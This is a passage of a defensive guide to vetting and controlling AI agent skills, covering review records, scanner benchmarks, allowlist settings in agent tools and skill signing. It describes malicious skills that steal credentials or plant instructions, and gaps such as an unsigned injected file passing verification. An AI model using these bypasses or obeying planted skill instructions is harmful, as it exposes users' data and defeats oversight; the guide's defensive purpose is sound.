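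NVIDIA considers a card complete when a reviewer can understand the skill from it without first opening the code. But the author usually supplies the information, so the reviewer has to compare the card with the files before relying on it.

The firm's record also needs the review's findings and the decision:

```
Skill:         invoice-matcher, version 1.1
Purpose:       Match suppliers' invoices to purchase orders
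Author:        Maria
Owner:         Head of accounts payable
Risk tier:     High
Needs:         Read access to purchase orders; rates.example.com
Scan:          High finding accepted: outside address needed for
               exchange rates. Medium finding fixed: now declared.
Trial:         Script sends only a currency and a date
Usefulness:    39 of 40 invoices correct; 30 without the skill
Changes made:  Less data sent; no closest-order matching;
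               narrower description; approver added
Known risk:    A wrong exchange rate could hide an overcharge.
               The approver must check rates on foreign invoices.
Reviewers:     Security engineer; financial controller
Decision:      Approved for the finance team's invoice agent only
Approved by:   Head of IT security, 4 December 2026
Review again:  At the next version, or by 4 June 2027
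```

The record gives a reason for accepting the high-severity finding, so the next reviewer does not have to investigate it from the beginning. It also limits the approval to one agent, because another team's agent might have wider access.

Software can enforce the separation between author and approver. In Amazon's Agent Registry, a catalogue of agents and tools, publishers submit records and curators approve or reject them, according to AWS. But if an administrator turns on automatic approval, AWS publishes each submitted record without a curator's review. When the IT company Classmethod tried the preview version, the approval button appeared as usual in the console, and the company had to look into the permission settings to find out how to separate creators from approvers. A company should try to approve a skill from an author's account and confirm that the system refuses.

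### Granting an exception

Sometimes a team needs a skill before it has passed every check. Suppose it is the end of the month and Maria's script still sends whole invoices to the exchange-rate service. She has corrected the skill's text, but the developer who can fix the script is away.

The security manager could allow the unfinished version for three days, only for invoices in the firm's own currency, with `rates.example.com` blocked. The finance team could then process most of its invoices without exposing suppliers' bank details. The record should include the reason for the exception, its restrictions, the person responsible and the end time. The registry should remove the permission automatically then, because people tend to forget temporary exceptions that work.

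Maria and the head of accounts payable should not be able to grant the exception themselves, because they want the work finished. Some failures should have no exception, so a skill that steals passwords should be rejected even when a deadline is near.

### Full manual review or automated triage

In full manual review, a person reads every submitted skill. Automated triage is far cheaper because a scanner sorts the skills first and people read only those that look suspicious. Etteib and colleagues estimated that a language model could read all 134,934 skills in their survey for about $76, or for $34 if another program first selected the most relevant passages. At an assumed wage of $80 an hour, a half-hour manual review of one skill costs $40.

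Half an hour per skill is a reasonable minimum to plan for a review. Li and colleagues gave each task submitted to SkillsBench at least one 30-minute review after automated checks, though they were reviewing benchmark tasks and not mainly looking for attacks. At that rate, one person would need about 19 years to read the 68,096 skills that ClawHub had in July, and five working weeks to read the 375 most popular skills on skills.sh. A public hub has little choice but to automate its reviews, but a company that needs a few dozen skills can have someone read them all.

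How long a skill waits for review depends mostly on the queue. If a reviewer has five hours a week and each skill takes half an hour, the firm can review ten a week. If staff submit 15, the backlog grows by five every week, and some people will install skills on their own computers instead of waiting. An automated scan takes seconds or minutes, so the firm can at least reject obvious attacks and return skills with simple mistakes to their authors the same day.

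Triage saves less work when the scanner raises many alarms. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which they had its results. If it flagged a company's submissions at the same rate and a person reviewed every flagged skill, 100 submissions would still take about 23 hours to review, compared with 50 hours for reading them all. Reviewers who see many false alarms may also start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

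The greater danger is a bad skill that no human reviews. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a system that sends skills with a high risk score to human reviewers, but the system examines only the text, so an attack that exists only in a bundled script needs a separate check. A scanner would also have no basis for sending a reviewer a harmless-looking instruction such as Maria's closest-order rule.

Manual review has different weaknesses from automated scanning. Reviewers get tired, miss details in long scripts and, like those in the survey by Etteib and colleagues, do not always agree on what counts as malicious. Attackers can also hide instructions in characters that are invisible on screen but easy for a program to find. An automated scan is therefore still needed even when someone reads every skill.

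Most skills are short enough for a person to read. Li and colleagues found that the typical SKILL.md file has about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages of text, and the typical skill folder has about 1,800 in total. The largest folder they found exceeded 1.6 gigabytes. Nobody could review that much properly, so a company can reasonably reject such a skill or ask for a smaller one.

A company with a few submissions a week should probably scan every skill, have a person read it, and use the risk tier to decide how much further testing it needs. A company with hundreds of submissions might let low-risk skills through on the scan and usefulness test alone. It should then have someone read a random sample of those each month, because otherwise it would have no way to find out what the scanner misses.

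## How well skill scanners work

A scanner can miss a malicious skill or flag a harmless one. Recall measures the first kind of mistake, since it is the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches. The false positive rate measures the second. A scanner that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so neither figure means much alone. Researchers often combine recall with precision, the share of flagged skills that really are malicious, in a score called F1:

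```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 is convenient for ranking scanners on one set of skills, but it depends on what share of those skills are malicious. At least half the skills in most published test sets are malicious, while recent surveys of public hubs have found that well under 1% are.

### From findings to a block

A scanner first lists its findings, usually with a severity rating for each. It then applies a rule to decide whether they justify blocking the skill.

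The simplest scanners use only fixed rules. ClawHub's moderation engine searches each file for patterns that suggest credential theft, hidden instructions and similar problems. The open-source scanner skillscan-security also looks for combinations, such as reading a secret and contacting the network. It blocks a skill if a finding matches one of its blocking rules or if the combined score reaches 70. Fixed rules are fast, but they detect only the problems someone has written a rule for.

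Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector add a language model. In skill-scanner, the rules run first and trace how data moves through shell and Python code. The scanner then sends the skill's contents to the model in a single prompt to get the model's own findings. The model can add findings or raise the severity of existing ones, but it cannot remove anything the rules found.

SkillSpector gives the model more influence. Three model-based analysers inspect each file for particular problems, such as a mismatch between what the skill declares and what it does. The model then reviews all the findings, including those from the rules, and discards any that it cannot confirm with enough confidence. SkillSpector adds up the severity scores of the remaining findings and multiplies the total by a fixed factor if the skill contains executable scripts.

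AI-Infra-Guard, the Tencent scanner that ClawHub lists as A.I.G, uses an agent that searches the files for background, compares the code with the description in SKILL.md, and reviews its findings to remove false alarms. The scanner starts with a score of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each remaining finding.

The fourth scanner, skill-vetter, is itself a skill. It contains instructions for a coding agent to read every file in another skill, check them against a list of warning signs, and consider whether the requested permissions fit the stated purpose. The agent then gives a verdict without using a scoring formula.

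| Scanner | Design | What blocks a skill |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | Rules plus a model that can only add to them | Any high or critical finding |
| SkillSpector | Rules plus a model that can overrule them | A total severity score above a set threshold |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent that investigates in three stages | A score of 60 or less |
| skill-vetter | Coding agent following a written procedure | A verdict of "do not install" |

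AI-Infra-Guard doesn't give a verdict, so Yang and colleagues chose a cut-off of 60 for their tests. One high finding or two medium ones are enough to reach it. A skill could have ten medium findings and still pass skill-scanner. Two scanners can therefore report the same findings for a skill and give opposite verdicts.

### Six detectors on seven datasets

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a comparison of these six scanners on seven datasets. Two datasets contain skills from public hubs, and the other five contain attacks that researchers built. The team ran the scanners that need a language model with each of Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

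The abstract gives the sample size as 1,147 skills, but the correct figure appears to be 1,477. The table of datasets lists 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, which add up to 1,477, as do the counts for every scanner in the results.

The table below shows each scanner's results with rules alone, where possible, and with the model that gave it the highest F1. It also includes skill-vetter's results with GPT-5.4, its weakest model.

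| Scanner | Model | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | None | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| skillscan-security | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | None | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | None | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
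| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 performed best overall, missing 62 malicious skills and flagging 37 benign ones. No hub in the study uses it. Among the scanners that hubs use, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 had the highest F1. It missed fewer malicious skills than skill-vetter but flagged nearly three times as many benign ones. The study could not examine the three scanners on skills.sh in the same way because they run only on their makers' servers.

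Language models greatly improved detection in these tests. The rules in skill-scanner caught 36.1% of malicious skills, and adding any of the three models raised this to at least 88.1%. But the choice of model mattered as much as the choice of scanner. SkillSpector caught 94.2% of malicious skills with GPT-5.4 and 68.7% with Qwen3.6.

A more expensive model did not reliably give better results. Checking 10,000 skills with skill-vetter would cost about $12 with Qwen3.6 and $5,100 with GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 flagged almost five times as many benign skills.

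The same scanner can also change its verdict on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran the model-based scanners three times with Qwen3.6. On one of the two datasets from public hubs, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts for 64.3% of skills, SkillSpector for 57.4%, skill-vetter for 33.3% and skill-scanner for 16.3%. Most overall scores barely moved because mistakes in one run roughly cancelled out those in another, but that doesn't make the verdict on a single skill more reliable. A company that lets authors rerun a failed scan should keep every verdict and not let a later pass erase an earlier failure.

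### Why scanners make mistakes

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or to files and settings on the user's computer. In nearly half of these, the skill was doing something ordinary, such as signing in to the service it was made for. One skill that makes phone calls failed the scan because it sent its access key to the company that issued the key.

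*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a guide to scan results published by the maintainers of a library of research skills. The guide lists three rules that systematically give false positives when a skill reads its own key and calls its own service. A fourth rule with a similar name found a real fault, which turning off the whole family of noisy rules would have hidden. The maintainers fixed it.

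Another 19% of the findings concerned code that an attacker might exploit, such as a command that runs with outside input. An attacker could control the input in only 1% of these. Other false alarms came from missing documentation, such as an undeclared permission, or from words that scanners took out of context. One scanner treated "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" as an attempt to escape control, though the line only described the next step of the skill's task.

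Some of these findings would still be useful to a reviewer. An undeclared permission or a package with a known fault is worth correcting, but it is not evidence of an attack.

Why a scanner misses an attack depends on its design. Scanners that use only rules usually fail to detect the attack, either because nobody has written a suitable rule or because the harmful step is in ordinary prose. Model-based scanners more often detect the attack but still let the skill through, which accounted for between 64.3% and 90.4% of their misses, depending on the scanner.

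In 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models, the agent had identified the harmful content. In 92 of those 151, it dismissed the danger because the skill contained no executable code, even though another agent would have followed the instructions. AI-Infra-Guard found instructions to bias company valuations in a financial-analysis skill but dismissed them as a compliance matter, though they would be a serious attack on a bank.

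A buyer should therefore read a scanner's findings as well as its verdicts. If the scanner found the harmful step but rated it too low, a different threshold or clearer instructions might fix the problem, but changing the threshold won't help if the scanner missed the step.

Yang and colleagues gave skill-vetter clearer instructions, telling it not to dismiss an attack just because it contained no code or caused no immediate harm, and adding guidance on recognising harmless behaviour. With GPT-5.4, the number of benign skills it flagged in a fresh sample of 150 fell from an average of 66 to 9, while missed attacks fell from 11 to 6 out of 150. F1 improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset they tried.

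In the same experiment, the original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed an average of 109 of 154 malicious skills, or about 71%, on SkillSafetyBench, a dataset the team had not used before. The same combination had missed only 7.0% in the main test. With the new instructions, it missed 114 of the 154.

### Attacks through code and through instructions

MalSkillBench, built by Guo and colleagues, can show which kinds of attack a scanner misses. It contains 4,000 benign skills and 3,944 malicious ones, 3,214 of which the team generated.

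The team ran each generated skill in isolation, giving a coding agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose and recording the files, programs and network connections the agent used. They added a skill to the collection if the record contained a sign of the intended attack, such as a connection to a particular address, or if a language model judged with enough confidence that the attack had occurred. Two researchers then checked 300 of the skills and agreed with all the labels.

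This is good evidence for attacks through code, which leave clear traces. Attacks that work only through instructions leave none, so their labels depend on the language model's judgement. The benign labels are even less reliable, because Guo and colleagues took the most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the hub's screening and did not report checking each one by hand.

The comparison covered 12 configurations of scanners made for skills, including two scanners tested both with and without a language model. The best was the full version of a scanner from the software company Sentry, with an F1 of 88.6%. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign ones.

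| Scanner | Caught, attacks through code | Caught, attacks through instructions | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full version | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| skill-scanner with a model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| skill-scanner, rules alone | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

Most scanners were much worse at detecting attacks through instructions than attacks through code. AI-Infra-Guard caught nearly every attack through code but missed a quarter of those through instructions. It caught only 35.8% of skills that made the agent give biased or false answers. Legitimate skills also tell an agent what role to take and how to respond, so a scanner has to judge whether those instructions serve the user.

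MalSkillBench says in its abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on attacks through instructions, but its detailed results contradict this. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of these attacks, though it also raised many false alarms.

Guo and colleagues also tested five scanners for software packages and six defences against prompt injection, and none reliably separated malicious skills from benign ones. Some caught nearly every malicious skill, but only by flagging nearly every skill; one flagged all 4,000 benign skills. The more selective tools missed most of the attacks.

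The choice of test set can even reverse a ranking. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the whole malicious collection but 87.9% of the 703 skills from real attacks, so a buyer who tested it only on past attacks would have thought it one of the best scanners available. Most of those 703 skills installed known malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of that kind. It caught only 9.1% of the 33 skills that stole credentials.

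### Results on unfamiliar skills

A scanner's maker can tune it to do well on a known dataset, so buyers need to know how it does on skills from elsewhere. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MaliciousSkillBench*, which combines 9,740 skills from several public collections. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the skills, then tested it on collections it had not seen. It still caught 95.6% of malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of benign ones, apparently because it had learned to classify unfamiliar skills as malicious.

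The collections' labels also conflicted on which skills were malicious, so no scanner could have matched them all. Wang, Liu and colleagues had to leave out 34 skills that one source had labelled malicious and another benign.

*SkillScreen* used the same benchmark to measure how many false alarms a company would have to accept to catch 99% of malicious skills. When the attacks were new but the benign skills came from familiar sources, SkillScreen's small trained model flagged 22.6% of the benign skills. When all the skills came from new sources, it flagged 50.5%. To catch the same share of malicious skills, general-purpose language models flagged about 87% to 100% of benign skills in the test of new attacks. These models give only a few distinct scores, so a threshold low enough to catch the last few attacks also flags many benign skills.

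A scanner's published recall depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues measured 52.0% recall for SkillSpector's rules. In the SkillScreen tests, a later version of the same rules caught 10.5% of malicious skills in one part of the benchmark and 1.3% in another.

Adding a language model to a skill scanner may not improve its results. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's skill-scanner on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Applying a threshold to the number of alerts caught 91% of the malicious skills and flagged 55% of the benign ones. With a small language model turned on and the scanner's own verdict used instead of the alert count, the scanner caught 85% of the malicious skills and flagged 67% of the benign ones. Because the decision rule also changed, the language model may not have caused all of the decline.

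Some attacks are hard for fixed rules to detect because they closely resemble ordinary work. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a rule-based scanner and tested it on 16 kinds of attack. It caught 93% of the skills that sent data to an outsider but only 42% of those that used prompt injection. It caught none of the 11 skills that damaged the user's files, because legitimate clean-up scripts use the same commands. These groups were small, so the percentages could easily change, but the explanation for the missed file-damaging skills is convincing.

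Running a skill can help separate such cases. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a scanner that runs a skill in a test environment and checks whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is off and whether the advertised task needs that effect. On the SkillTrustBench benchmark, it caught 96.12% of harmful skills and flagged 4.15% of benign ones, while other scanners that used models or agents flagged between 42.85% and 53.68% of them. But Yang and colleagues obtained similar results without running any skills. On 300 skills from the same benchmark, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 caught about 94% of the malicious skills and flagged about 4% of the benign ones.

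#### When scanners disagree

The scanners on ClawHub often disagree. Xiong and Zhang found that three of them disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three had checked, or 38%. The scanners inspect different things, so some disagreement is useful. VirusTotal looks for known malware, for example, while SkillSpector focuses on risks specific to agents. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), which covered 67,453 skills, 81.9% of flags came from one scanner alone.

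A company using several scanners can block a skill when any one of them flags it, which catches more attacks but also brings in every scanner's false alarms. Requiring two scanners to flag a skill before blocking it leaves fewer alarms to check but misses more attacks.

Etteib and colleagues compared their detector with a larger model that reads the entire skill. In their detector, a small model finds the parts of a skill that attract most of its attention, which are likely to be the instructions an agent would follow, and the larger model judges only the top five. Of the 133 skills that both methods flagged, only 3 were false alarms. The detector alone produced 20 of the study's 27 false alarms, but it also caught 50 malicious skills that the full reading missed. The full reading caught 22 that the detector missed. Agreement between the methods is therefore a good reason to review a skill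 sooner, but reviewing only the skills that both flagged would have missed the 72 malicious ones that only one method caught.

### How many alarms are real

In the six-detector study, 60% of the skills were malicious. But on a hub, malicious skills are so rare that even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose that a hub has 10,000 skills and that 157 in every 98,380 are malicious, as in the January survey of SkillsMP and skills.rest. If skill-vetter has the same error rates there as in the study by Yang and colleagues, the sum is:

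```
Malicious skills:        10,000 × 157 / 98,380  ≈ 16
Malicious and flagged:   16 × 0.930             ≈ 15
Benign and flagged:      9,984 × 0.063          ≈ 629
Real share of alarms:    15 / (15 + 629)        ≈ 2.3%
```

Yang and colleagues accepted only 95 of those 157 skills as malicious. With that lower figure, about 1.4% of the alarms would be real.

If a reviewer spends half an hour on each alarm, the 644 alarms will take 322 hours, or about eight working weeks. That is more than 21 hours for each malicious skill found. The next table shows the same calculation for other scanners, using the higher estimate of 16 malicious skills. The rates for Sentry and VirusTotal come from MalSkillBench.

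| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 16 | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 15 | 629 | 2.3% | 322 |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 15 | 1,777 | 0.8% | 896 |
| Sentry, full version | 16 | 2,339 | 0.7% | 1,177 |
| VirusTotal | 3 | 10 | 26% | 7 |

VirusTotal took only seven hours, so it makes sense to run it first. Its false positive rate was low, but MalSkillBench probably understates it, because the benchmark's benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which used VirusTotal for part of 2026.

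At skill-vetter's recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.15% for half the alarms to be real. None of the model-based scanners in the six-detector study had a rate close to that. By the same calculation, a pass is more informative than an alarm, because the skills that passed would include only about one of the 16 malicious ones and more than 9,000 harmless ones. But if the hub's attacks resembled those in SkillSafetyBench, about 11 of the 16 would pass.

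A company that checks a few skills at a time has a much easier job than a hub. At skill-vetter's rates, 100 harmless submissions would produce about six false alarms and three hours of work.

#### Why the rates may be different on a hub

These calculations assume that a scanner makes mistakes as often on a hub as in a test. SkillSpector may do much worse on a hub. In the six-detector study, it flagged between 7.0% and 22.2% of benign skills, depending on the model, but on ClawHub it advised against installing 45.8% of skills. Malicious skills are far too rare to account for the difference. One likely reason is that the researchers excluded skills with unclear intent or honest but risky behaviour, which are common on hubs.

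Wang and colleagues' MALSKILLS detector raised far fewer false alarms in a survey of seven hubs than its test suggested. In the test, which used 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, it flagged 5% of the benign ones. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 7,500 skills in the survey, but it flagged only 620 in total, and nearly two-thirds of those were malicious. The number of malicious skills it missed is unknown because the team reviewed only the skills it flagged.

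Etteib and colleagues also kept alarms low by choosing a strict threshold. In laboratory tests, their detector caught only 52.4% of malicious skills but raised no false alarms. In their survey of three hubs, reviewers confirmed that 36% of the flagged skills they read were malicious. The reported precision is higher, at 83%, because it excludes offensive security tools and skills on which the reviewers could not agree. Such a detector may suit a hub with few reviewers better than one that catches nearly everything but raises more alarms than the staff can check.

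A low alarm rate doesn't prove that a scanner works well. The *SkillsMetric* scanner flagged only 1.75% of 138,133 skills, but the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools. The scan covered only the SKILL.md files, so it would have missed an attack in a separate script.

The tests may also overstate how well scanners work because many of the attacks follow a few designs. An attacker who tries to evade a particular scanner will probably succeed more often than the attacks in any of these tests did.

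### Testing a scanner before buying it

A buyer testing a scanner should start with harmless skills that its own staff want to use. A person should check each skill first, because a hub's approval is weak evidence that it is safe. The set should include skills that sign in to services, install software or administer computers. These cause many of the false alarms, so a scanner that does well on guides to writing may be useless for an IT department.

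The set also has to be large enough. If a scanner flags none of *n* harmless skills, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The laboratory test by Etteib and colleagues had 120 harmless skills, so even a result of no false positives would be compatible with a rate of up to 2.5%. On a hub with 10,000 harmless skills, that could mean up to 250 false positives. This uncertainty is acceptable for a company that expects 50 submissions a year, but a hub needs a larger test set.

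Malicious test skills should come from several published collections, including some newer than the scanner, and should be kept on an isolated machine. The tester should report separate results for attacks through code, attacks through instructions, and skills taken from real incidents, because an average would hide a weakness like VirusTotal's. Small differences in recall mean little in a small test. With 100 malicious skills, a measured recall of 93% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, too wide to separate skill-vetter from skill-scanner.

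The buyer must test the scanner with the same version, language model and settings that the company will use. The buyer should scan each skill at least three times and record how many verdicts change, and should also check what the scanner does when it can't read part of a skill. In 39 of the 66 cases where skill-scanner's rules and model both missed an attack, the model had never received the skill's main instructions. A scanner should report such a scan as incomplete, not as a pass or as evidence of malice.

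The number of alarms that staff can review limits how sensitive the scanner can be:

```
Highest workable false positive rate ≈ alarms staff can review / skills submitted
```

Suppose a reviewer has time for ten alarms a week. If staff submit 50 skills a week, the company can tolerate a false positive rate of about 20%, so even skill-scanner's 17.8% would be manageable. With the same reviewer, a hub that receives 1,000 skills a week could tolerate only 1%. The buyer should choose the setting that catches the most malicious skills while staying within this limit.

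Scanners often work better with two score thresholds than with one. *SkillsMetric* proposes sending skills with a moderate score for closer review and automatically blocking only those with a high score. This keeps an uncertain finding from stopping someone's work without human review. If a company already has someone read every skill, the lower threshold can be very sensitive, because an extra alarm adds only a few minutes to the review.

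The buyer should choose the thresholds on half of the test skills and check them on the other half, ideally from different sources. The thresholds in *SkillScreen* flagged 8% to 11% of benign skills from the sources used to set them, but 56% to 64% of those from new sources. The buyer should therefore repeat the test when it starts accepting skills from a new hub or department, and whenever the scanner or its language model changes.

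## Releasing approved skills and blocking the rest

A skill registry records which skills a company has approved, but it does not stop an agent from loading others. The agent's software looks for skills in several places and offers the model whatever it finds. To enforce its approvals, the company needs a program that compares each skill with the approved list before the agent uses it and blocks any that do not match.

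Many skills reach an agent without anyone visiting a public hub. A developer who copies a code repository also copies any skills in it, and an employee can write a skill in a text editor and save it to their home folder. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can now deliver skills too. The protocol's skills working group completed an official extension for this on 13 September 2026, but the group's charter does not let it dictate how programs that connect to a server behave. The software company Arcade wrote in *Skills Over MCP explained*, published before the extension was final, that support is optional for both servers and the programs that connect to them. A company therefore can't assume that two agents will treat a server's skills alike.

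### Four places to enforce the list

An agent program's managed settings are rules that an administrator sets and users cannot override. They apply closest to the moment a skill loads, so they can cover every route by which it arrives, but only in that program. A private registry controls the skills it serves. Device management software puts settings and approved files on company computers, but it does not normally detect which skill an agent is about to load. A network gateway, which filters the company's internet traffic, can block public hubs, but it can't detect a skill already on the disk or easily distinguish a skill on GitHub from the other code there.

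| Enforced by | Skill in a code repository | Skill a user writes | Skill from an MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | Closed, if the program has a setting for it | Closed, if the program has a setting for it | Closed, if the program has a setting for it |
| Private registry | Open, unless the agent checks every skill with the registry | Open, with the same exception | Open, with the same exception |
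| Device management | Open, though a scan may find the skill later | Open, though a scan may find the skill later | Open |
| Network gateway | Open, if staff may use the site that hosts the code | Open | Closed for outside servers that the gateway blocks |

These controls work best together. Device management can deliver the managed settings, which can then limit the agent to the private registry. Device management can also help find skills that bypassed both the settings and the registry. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends tools such as StepSecurity's Dev Machine Guard, which shows which skills are on developers' computers, which agents can load each one, and whether it contains executable code. For a single team with fewer than ten skills, Trent considers it enough to have a Git repository, an inventory table and a review checklist.

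None of the four prevents an employee from pasting a skill's instructions into a chat or asking the agent to open SKILL.md as an ordinary file. The agent may then follow the text as it would a loaded skill. Blocking only stops skills from loading through the usual routes, so the agent's permissions still have to limit the damage from instructions that arrive another way.

### Claude Code

Claude Code gets plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list plugins and where to download them. A company that wants to allow only its own marketplace could use these managed settings:

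```
{
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    { "source": "github", "repo": "acme-corp/approved-skills" }
  ],
  "strictPluginOnlyCustomization": true,
  "disableSideloadFlags": true,
  "disableDirectMcpSkills": true
}
```

The first setting restricts where plugins may come from. If an administrator leaves it out, users can add any marketplace. An empty list blocks every marketplace, including Anthropic's. With this setting alone, users could still load ordinary skills from a repository or their home folder.

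The second setting closes those routes. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, it also blocks skills that Claude Code copies from a user's claude.ai account and skills from MCP servers that users or projects add. Claude Code still loads its built-in skills, those in installed plugins, and those that administrators put in its managed policy directory. The third setting rejects command-line options that would load a plugin or MCP server for a single run.

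Skills can still arrive through connectors, the MCP servers that a user adds through claude.ai. The fourth setting turns off skills from every other MCP server. An administrator can turn off connectors with `disableClaudeAiConnectors`, but staff then lose their tools too.

Administrators can deliver the settings from Anthropic's servers, through device management or in a file on each computer. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that Claude Code normally uses only the highest-ranked of these sources and ignores most of what the others contain. Settings from the server rank highest. If a company had put its skill restrictions in a file on each laptop and an administrator later set the default language in the web console, Claude Code would stop applying the restrictions on marketplaces and on skills in repositories and home folders, without warning. It would still block skills from MCP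 servers other than connectors, because `disableDirectMcpSkills` is one of the few settings it reads from every source. Administrators can keep the other restrictions in force by setting Claude Code to merge the sources.

The settings also do not reach every session. Sessions on Anthropic's cloud do not read a laptop's settings file, so a company that allows Claude Code sessions there must also deliver the restrictions from the server. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, never fetches Claude Code's settings from the server, so on a user's computer it needs the file or a device management policy. Claude Code reads the same file or policy there, so one copy can cover both products on company computers.

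Claude Code refuses to start if the settings file is not valid JSON (the format in the example above), but if the operating system denies access to the file and no other source supplies a policy, every session starts without the file's restrictions. Before version 2.1.277, a single invalid entry in the marketplace list made Claude Code discard the whole list. A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can also edit the file or use another agent, which Anthropic notes these settings do not control.

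### Codex and GitHub Copilot

OpenAI's Codex is harder to restrict. The places where Codex looks for shared skills, as OpenAI listed them in January 2026, include the current folder, the folders above it in a repository, the user's home folder and a system folder. Users can also add plugin marketplaces from GitHub, any other Git address or a local folder, according to OpenAI's *Package your plugin*.

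As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* described central controls over MCP servers, hooks and network addresses, but none over where skills come from. The full list of settings was in a separate reference, which an administrator should check before concluding that Codex lacks such a control. The MCP server list is fairly strict, since a server must match an approved entry in both its name and its command or web address.

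Codex can also run without the restrictions that a company sets in OpenAI's cloud. This happens when it finds no valid saved copy of them and then fails to download one. A company can cover this case by using device management to put the same restrictions in the computer's system folder.

In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a marketplace allowlist for Copilot called `strictKnownMarketplaces`, as in Claude Code. It covers Copilot's command-line program and the VS Code editor and was in public preview at launch. GitHub describes it as a control on installing plugins, so it may not block a skill folder in a repository, and a company should test this before relying on it.

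### When a registry's policies block nothing

JFrog sells a private skill registry that scans each skill and applies the customer's policies. One policy might block every skill without a completed scan, and another might allow only listed versions. When a coding agent tries to use a skill that breaks a policy, the user sees a message that names the policy.

This works only if one of the company's main administrators has turned on Preview mode for skill enforcement. JFrog's *Govern the Skills Registry* warns that without it, administrators can create and view policies, but the policies will never block a skill. An auditor who looked only at the policy page would see a complete set of rules and could easily conclude they were in force, so the auditor needs to see the registry refuse a skill.

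Some people can bypass the checks even with Preview mode on. If JFrog has not stored and scanned a skill, what happens depends on the user's role in the project:

| Role | What the person can do with an unscanned skill |
|---|---|
| Model Governor | Use it immediately, without a scan or policy check |
| Model Developer | Submit it for a scan and policy check by trying to use it |
| Neither role | Use it only after publishing it and passing a scan |

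The company should therefore treat the Model Governor role as permission to grant exceptions and give it to very few people.

JFrog says the code editor Cursor puts a skill's full contents into the chat as soon as the skill is available, whatever its scan or policy status. The user may see a message that the skill is blocked when its instructions are already in the model's context and could still influence the agent. JFrog advises starting a new chat to remove them. Keeping an untrusted skill's files off the computer is safer.

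### Signing a skill

A company also needs to know that the skill it downloads is the one that reviewers examined. NVIDIA signs its published skills with OMS, short for OpenSSF Model Signing, a method first made for AI models. The process has four steps:

1. The publisher runs every file through a hash function, which turns it into a short value. Changing even one character of the file gives a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
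2. The publisher lists the files with their hashes and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
3. The publisher ships the signature in a separate file, `skill.oms.sig`, so that signing does not alter the skill.
4. Before installing the skill, the customer's software uses NVIDIA's public certificate to check the signature. It then calculates the hashes again and compares them with the signed list.

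For the expense skill from the beginning, the list might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
SKILL.md               4f1c...a2
scripts/totals.py      9b07...3e
references/policy.md   c5d8...71
```

If someone changes `totals.py` after signing, its new hash will not match the list. The attacker could also change the list, but would then need NVIDIA's private key to sign it again.

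NVIDIA's example verification command includes the option `--ignore-unsigned-files`, which makes the check skip files that are missing from the signed list. An attacker could therefore add a file called `csv.py` to the `scripts` folder. When Python runs `totals.py`, it looks in that folder before its own library, so if `totals.py` imports the standard `csv` module, Python would run the attacker's file instead. The check would still pass because all the original files would match their hashes. A company should leave the option out and investigate any unsigned file that makes the check fail.

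A valid signature proves where the skill came from and that nobody has changed the signed files since. This holds only if the private key is still secret and the customer has the real certificate. If the customer downloads the certificate from the same place as the skill, an attacker who controls that place could replace both.

The signature does not prove the skill is safe. A publisher can sign a malicious skill, or one with an honest mistake such as Maria's rule about the closest purchase order. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature. NVIDIA therefore treats scanning, evaluation and signing as answers to separate questions.

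NVIDIA says that its skill cards remove the need for a manual audit at every installation. That is reasonable for a company that trusts NVIDIA's review and installs a version it has already approved itself. But NVIDIA can't know a company's own rules, such as who must approve a payment. After its own review, the company should record the hashes it approved or sign the skill with its own key, and the agent's computer should check for that approval as well as NVIDIA's signature.

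### Pinning a version

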